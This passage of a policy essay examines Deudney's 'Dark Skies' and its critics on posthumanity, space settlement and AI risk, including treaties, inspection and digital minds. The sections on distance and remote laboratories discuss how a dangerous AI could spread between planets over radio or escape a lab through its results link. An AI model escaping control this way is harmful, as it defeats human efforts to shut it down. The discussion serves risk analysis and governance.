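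But Owe might not be satisfied with the trillion posthumans. If they lived in sterile habitats with no other species, they would have preserved intelligence but lost most of what ecocentrism values. Owe asks how a future with only one form of being, whether human, posthuman or AI, could be better than one with trillions of forms. Owe also sees advantages in building Earth-like habitats, partly because living things might have to adapt less to them than to another planet. Such habitats would reduce the pressure on settlers to become posthuman, although keeping them human is not Owe's purpose.

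### Reasons to keep humans in existence

McCluskey thinks Deudney places little moral value on most beings who have adapted to new environments, and is tempted to dismiss him as a xenophobe. McCluskey admits that this reaction mostly reflects his own cultural values, and that people with a broader idea of what counts as a person could criticise him in the same way.

Deudney's position doesn't require contempt for posthumans. A person could hold that any posthumans who come to exist deserve full moral consideration and still think it would be a great loss if there were no more humans, just as someone can want their language to survive without thinking less of people who speak another.

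Deudney needs a reason to regret the end of humanity even if it harms nobody. The New Atlantis finds one in the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Deudney does not cite. Jonas thought the greatest challenge facing humanity was to ensure that humans as such continue to exist. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he argued that modern technology had made this a duty by giving people the power to destroy or remake their own kind. For Jonas, the duty is to the idea of humanity rather than to particular future people, who do not exist yet and have no right to be born.

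Part of Jonas's reasoning might also apply to posthumans. He valued humans partly because they are the only beings known to take responsibility for others, and posthumans might do that as well or better. But he was wary of redesigning people, because those who do it would be risking something they did not make and might not be able to restore. The risk would be greater if it was hard to tell whether the new beings had any experiences. Humans are known to be capable of good lives, and if none were left, there might be nobody who could correct a mistake.

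The New Atlantis reviewer also doubts that later generations would thank Deudney. He imagines a European around 1700 who correctly foresees what settling the Americas will do to Europe's old order, and urges governments to keep contact to a minimum. People today are mostly comfortable with changes that would have horrified him, and most of them would never have been born if governments had listened. Posthumans might likewise find Deudney's worries quaint. But the reviewer concedes that if Europeans had not settled the Americas, the people living now would be just as content with their own history. If each population would approve of the history that produced it, that approval can't show which history was better.

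### Gradual and chosen change

Most people would see a difference between a species that dies out and one that slowly turns into another. Modern humans descend from earlier species, and few people think of the loss of those ancestors as a catastrophe. But small changes can add up to a large one. If each generation altered 5 per cent of the original human traits it inherited, children would always closely resemble their parents, yet after 40 generations, or about a thousand years, only about 13 per cent of the original traits (0.95<sup>40</sup>) would remain.

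Bostrom discusses what the geographer Jared Diamond calls "creeping normalcy", the danger that people will accept a harmful change in tiny steps when they would have resisted it as a single leap. One safeguard would be to ask whether people today would agree to the final result all at once. But a European of 1700 would have rejected much of the present world on that test, including things most people now regard as progress.

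Biology doesn't provide an obvious line either. If humans are those who can have children together, a small change to the chromosomes could create a new species whose members think and feel exactly as people do now, while someone with a radically different mind might still have children with an ordinary human. Descent is too broad a test, because many living people have some Neanderthal ancestry and few would say the Neanderthals survived. A test based on minds, such as whether the descendants could still understand human friendship, grief and art, comes closer to what people seem to fear losing. It has no sharp boundary, but the difference can still be real, as it is between children and adults.

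Choice also matters, but it is hard to secure across generations. Unlike an adult who agrees to a brain implant, a child has no say in the genes its parents pick. Even adults might feel forced to change if altered people got all the best jobs. And thousands of free decisions could together end humanity without anyone having chosen that outcome.

It would help if people who wanted to stay human could do so. Levin suggests that posthumans may inherit the Moon and Mars while the Earth is left to humans as a sanctuary. This outcome, the last in the table, is acceptable by both Deudney's standard and Bostrom's. Deudney could still object that the two groups would go to war, but not that posthumans had replaced humans, as long as enough people on the Earth kept choosing to have human children.

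## Artificial intelligence and the case for restraint

AI could give humanity successors without anyone altering a human body or leaving Earth. *Dark Skies* treats AI as a disaster that people hope to escape by going into space, as a part of posthuman life, and as a technology that would be harder to control once humans lived on several worlds.

The New Books Network's description of the book includes "runaway artificial superintelligence" among the catastrophes that make it seem sensible to look beyond the Earth. Globus also reasons this way, listing out-of-control technology as one of five threats that could exterminate a humanity confined to one planet. His examples include the "Paper Clip Apocalypse", a thought experiment in which an AI built to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into them. He expects settlers elsewhere to survive such a disaster and bring life back to the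 Earth.

In *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, a later essay on NASA's first test of deflecting an asteroid, Deudney (2023) briefly discusses AI as a successor to humans. He writes that visions of space expansion usually come with "silicon successionist" scenarios, in which humans evolve into supercomputers. He traces these scenarios to Russian thinkers whom he calls quasi-religious, and says the scenarios are now central to longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. He appears to have published nothing else on AI since *Dark Skies*.

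Deudney has worried about automated weapons for much longer. In *Whole Earth Security* (1983) he called them "destruction entrusted automatic devices", or DEAD. He explained in 2016 that nuclear missiles arrive too fast for humans to decide how to respond, which tempts rival states to leave the decision to computers. The danger comes from the rivalry and the speed, and would exist even if the computers worked as their designers intended.

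### How settlement could weaken limits on AI

Rivalry also causes restraint reversal. Suppose governments on Earth agree to limit how powerful an AI anyone may build, and they inspect one another's data centres to check. A colony on Mars then refuses to join. According to Fenwick, Deudney thinks Earth could not stop the colony from building an unfriendly AI (one whose goals conflict with human welfare), because the colony would be outside its direct influence. Governments on Earth might then drop their own limits for fear of falling behind.

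Globus replies that nobody can know centuries in advance how treaties will fare, and that a treaty can do harm if one side cheats. He thinks it unwise to give up the safety of many settlements for a slightly better chance of agreement. States on Earth could also ruin an AI treaty in the same way, even if there were no colonies on Mars. Colonies would add rivals and make inspection harder, but Deudney has to show that this matters much compared with the rivalry that already exists.

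Monster multiplication is easier to put into numbers. If every group that develops advanced AI has the same small chance of causing a disaster, a hundred times as many groups will cause about a hundred times as many disasters. Globus does not dispute this, but answers that a single disaster could kill everyone on one planet but would have to be much bigger to reach every settlement.

Suppose that any such disaster would end humanity if everyone lived on Earth. A hundredfold increase in the number of groups would then make extinction less likely only if fewer than one disaster in a hundred spread to all the settlements. Germs might meet that condition, since a quarantine between planets would be easy to enforce. AI is a harder case because software can spread between planets without a spaceship.

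### What distance would stop

Globus suggests that even an advanced superintelligence might have difficulty crossing the thousands or millions of kilometres of vacuum between settlements. This distance gives more protection against matter, which takes months to travel between planets, than against signals, which take minutes. The table below applies that distinction to Earth and Mars. Neither Deudney nor Globus sets out this analysis.

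| What has to travel | Time between Earth and Mars | Effect of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, persuasion and attacks on computers | 3 to 22 minutes | Short delay |
| A copy of an AI | About a day over a fast link | Short delay |
| Robots, weapons and factory equipment | Months | Strong barrier |
| Inspectors and soldiers | Months | Strong barrier |

The estimated time for copying an AI is based on a system with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, which makes a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a link at 100 million bits per second would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

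Distance would therefore delay people trying to shut down a dangerous AI much longer than it would delay the AI's software. This supports Deudney's worry about what a colony might build out of reach. Globus is right about an AI that had to attack with machines, because defenders would have months to see them coming. A copy sent by radio would also need suitable computers at the other end, and either someone willing to run it or a way to break in. A settlement that cut its links to other worlds in time could still be a refuge.

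The remote laboratories that Globus suggested for dangerous research, and Roy also favours, would work better for nanotechnology or germs than for AI. AI research is useful only if the results reach somebody, and a copy of the AI could escape over the same link that carries the results. Destroying the laboratory afterwards would not destroy that copy. Researchers can also isolate a computer on Earth by disconnecting it from every network, which is much cheaper than launching it.

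### If AI comes before colonies

Fenwick complains that Deudney doesn't consider how advanced AI, or the timing of its arrival, would affect space settlement, and adds that the book may matter less to readers who expect such AI fairly soon. Restraint reversal and monster multiplication both require independent settlements. If superintelligence arrives before any exist, governments will have only one another as rivals when they face it, and a ban on colonies will not have helped them.

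In 2020 Globus put runaway technology at least decades away, and colonies are not close either. In a 2026 statement quoted by The Space Review, Musk wrote that SpaceX could potentially build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in less than 10 years, but that one on Mars would take more than 20. His dates have often slipped. According to Scientific American, he suggested in 2016 that a Mars landing could happen by 2018, and later moved the date to 2022. Even a city built on time might depend on supplies from Earth for decades, and while it did, it could not safely defy Earth or outlive it.

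The same delay weakens the case for colonies as insurance. In one of the podcast interviews collected in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Zach Weinersmith argues that space settlements will do little to protect civilisation in the near future, "unless AI gets crazy good", in the words of the interview's heading. Very capable AI could design habitats and run the factories that build them, so independent colonies might follow much sooner than Musk expects, but they would still come too late to protect anyone from the AI that made them possible.

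SpaceX already plans to put AI in space ahead of most settlers. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026), Musk wants the lunar city to have factories for AI satellites and a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that would throw them into deep space. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved a related project, Starmind, which Gough's *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers* (2026) describes as the first AI data centre in orbit. Its million satellites would orbit the Earth, run on nearly constant sunlight, shed heat through radiators and communicate by laser.

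Neither project would have the isolation that Deudney fears in distant colonies. A signal reaches the Moon in about 1.3 seconds and low orbit in a few thousandths of a second, and the company that owns the satellites is on Earth and subject to courts there. But Gough reports that many people question why a purely American body can approve a project that affects the whole planet. Andreas Kaufer, who heads the European Southern Observatory, called for international mechanisms to assess such projects. He was concerned about the effect on astronomy and the night sky, but a treaty on orbital AI would need similar mechanisms.

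### Digital minds

Fenwick also finds little in *Dark Skies* about digital people, whose minds would run on computers, although many who expect humanity to settle the galaxy think its digital descendants will do it. Fenwick suspects this omission explains why Deudney does not take the enormous potential value of expansion seriously.

Digital settlers would need electricity and computers but no air, food or gravity. Deudney's account of alien generation begins with low gravity and radiation pushing settlers towards new bodies, and digital settlers would not face that pressure. Distance would also isolate settlements less, since a digital person could travel as a signal to any world with a computer that could receive them. Regular visits might keep distant societies familiar with each other.

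They might also make divergence much faster. A group that could edit its own minds would not have to wait for a new generation, and could become very strange to its neighbours within a year. It could also make thousands of copies of its most loyal members. Deudney's prediction of rival species could therefore come true without the biological steps he describes, and on Earth, where a ban on space colonies would not prevent it.

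### Reverse, regulate, relinquish

Deudney's remedy is to reverse some activities in space, regulate others and relinquish the rest. In a passage quoted by Milligan, he writes that humanity can now avoid disaster only by working out which projects to avoid and making certain that nobody carries them out. Crawford gives his definition of relinquishment as "completely forgoing a technology or activity". The main proposals, as Crawford, Law & Liberty and George Perkovich in Issues in Science and Technology's *An Inflection Point for Space* describe them, are these:

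| Activity | What Deudney proposes |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles that carry nuclear weapons | Dismantle them all |
| Orbiting weapons for attacking objects in orbit | Prevent their development and deployment |
| Large infrastructure in Earth orbit | Relinquish it |
| Colonies on Mars and asteroids | Relinquish them for at least several centuries |
| Asteroid deflection | Develop it only through an international consortium |
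| Earth observation and robotic science | Expand them |

The United States has already gone against one of these proposals. Salter (2026) reports in *The tragedy of the orbital commons* that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink acknowledged in September 2026 that the country has weapons in orbit, after decades of deliberate ambiguity.

The proposal on large infrastructure is the closest to current plans for AI. Deudney was thinking of huge projects meant to solve the Earth's energy, resource and environmental problems. In 2016 he argued that any such project would have military uses across the whole planet, and that it was unrealistic to expect its owners not to exploit them. A million data-centre satellites would be vast infrastructure, but they would not obviously make good weapons. He might oppose Starmind on these grounds, though he would need to adapt his argument somewhat.

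Deudney's programme, as reviewers describe it, contains no specific limits on AI or human enhancement on Earth. His general position, Cautious Soterianism, supports slowing and steering dangerous technologies, and his concern about restraint reversal implies that limits on AI are worth having. But in a passage quoted by Perkovich, he advises humanity to stay home and "survival-steer through the nuclear, climate, cyber, bio, and nano revolutions", a list that omits AI unless "cyber" includes it. His proposals address AI mostly indirectly, by keeping everyone on one planet, where a treaty could cover every laboratory.

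Deudney's work on nuclear weapons suggests what a treaty restraining AI might look like. Under his approach, states would accept mutual restraints, reduce their arsenals, and slow their weapons down so that humans had time to decide. Governments could similarly inspect one another's largest AI projects and keep automated systems from making military decisions faster than people can check them. Deudney has not worked this out for AI, and software would probably be harder for inspectors to count than missiles.

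Deudney's programme has a gap concerning robots. He wants more robotic science, and in the podcast interview excerpted by Literary Hub he attributed the progress of probes to general advances in sensors, computing and communications. If those advances continue, a research station on Mars could mine, build and carry out its own repairs without humans. It could acquire many of the powers that make Deudney fear human colonies without being one. A lasting ban would therefore have to specify how much robots may build.

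### Whether restraint is possible

Milligan agrees with Deudney about regulating asteroid deflection but sees no way to relinquish space expansion. He wishes humanity had given up nuclear weapons but finds it hard to imagine how it could have. He thinks even a tenfold increase in the danger would not make up for the lack of a political path. Discussing a textbook by the ethicist Brian Patrick Green, Milligan adds that AI, robotics and new biotechnology are already too widespread to remove.

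The objection is stronger for AI than for colonies. Nobody lives on Mars, and no company or voter would lose anything they already have if people stayed away. A colony would take years of visible launches, while an AI project can run in a data centre alongside ordinary commercial work. Deudney denies that anything "so difficult and dangerous" as colonising space is inevitable. That is plausible while colonisation remains difficult, but very capable AI could remove much of the difficulty.

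Some opponents of expansion would restrict more than Deudney. The philosopher Ben Bramble proposes that all new space activity in the short to medium term be purely scientific and run jointly by governments. In *Lunacy*, a review of Bramble's book, Foust (2026) says this is as unrealistic as a million-person city on Mars in 25 years, and thinks it would probably rule out communications and navigation satellites. Deudney avoids that problem because he would keep the satellites that people on Earth rely on.

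Enforcing restraint is also a problem for Deudney. Law & Liberty grants that monitoring would be easy because settlement requires so much equipment, but raises the question of what other countries would do if a great power broke the agreement. Even a small yearly risk of violation adds up over centuries. If five powers each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of founding a forbidden colony, the chance that none would do so in 300 years is 0.999<sup>1,500</sup>, or about 22 per cent. The others could force the offender to withdraw, but that might mean war between nuclear powers.

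Fenwick thinks Deudney says too little about the coercion needed to keep humanity on Earth. Deudney accuses expansionists of having goals so grand that they might justify any means, and Fenwick points out that preventing extinction could justify extreme oppression in the same way. Roy similarly thinks people will develop AI and enhancement unless a totalitarian world government stops them. He calls that cure very bad, though "perhaps not as bad as the disease". Deudney would reject it, since he counts a totalitarian world government among the dangers of expansion. But if he relies on states to restrain themselves voluntarily for centuries, he can't promise that the ban will hold.

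The book's caution also creates a problem of consistency. The New Atlantis finds each of Deudney's arguments strong, but says that together they make nearly any action or inaction look unacceptable. A comet from the edge of the solar system might arrive too quickly to deflect, which is a reason to keep a small colony on Mars. A consortium that controlled asteroid deflection might use its power to threaten others. A body strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project could itself become a tyranny, while a weaker one might miss a dangerous project.

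Globus complains that Deudney never compares such dangers, which anyone choosing between them has to do. Globus's own comparison favours settlement, because it would turn most existential threats into catastrophic ones. For AI, that depends on how many additional dangerous systems a settled solar system would produce and how often one would spread to every world. Neither Globus nor Deudney estimates either figure. McCluskey likewise finds little support for Deudney's prediction that his own policies would do better than those he opposes. McCluskey expects the disputed technologies to make people richer and longer-lived, and so less willing to fight, but he sees no hurry to settle space and would start in a few decades.

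### Government as an alternative

Crawford accepts much of Deudney's warning, including that expansion without government would be very dangerous, but he expects many of the activities involved to go ahead anyway because powerful states and companies want them. He also fears that if humanity waits several centuries, it could miss a narrow window for establishing itself in space. He would therefore build governing institutions as settlement proceeds. He would start with stronger United Nations oversight under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Moon Agreement of 1979, perhaps add a UN space agency, and work towards a federal world government that includes the colonies.

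A federation of this kind would address restraint reversal because the same law on AI would apply in California and on Mars. Inspectors could live in each settlement instead of travelling for months to reach it. Deudney also wants a limited, federal world government on Earth but doubts that it could extend across the solar system.

The world government Crawford imagines developing over a century might come early enough for Mars, but the most important decisions about AI could come decades sooner, while the laboratories are still on Earth and under separate governments. A treaty among the few countries able to build the most powerful systems would matter more for those decisions than either his federation or Deudney's ban on colonies.
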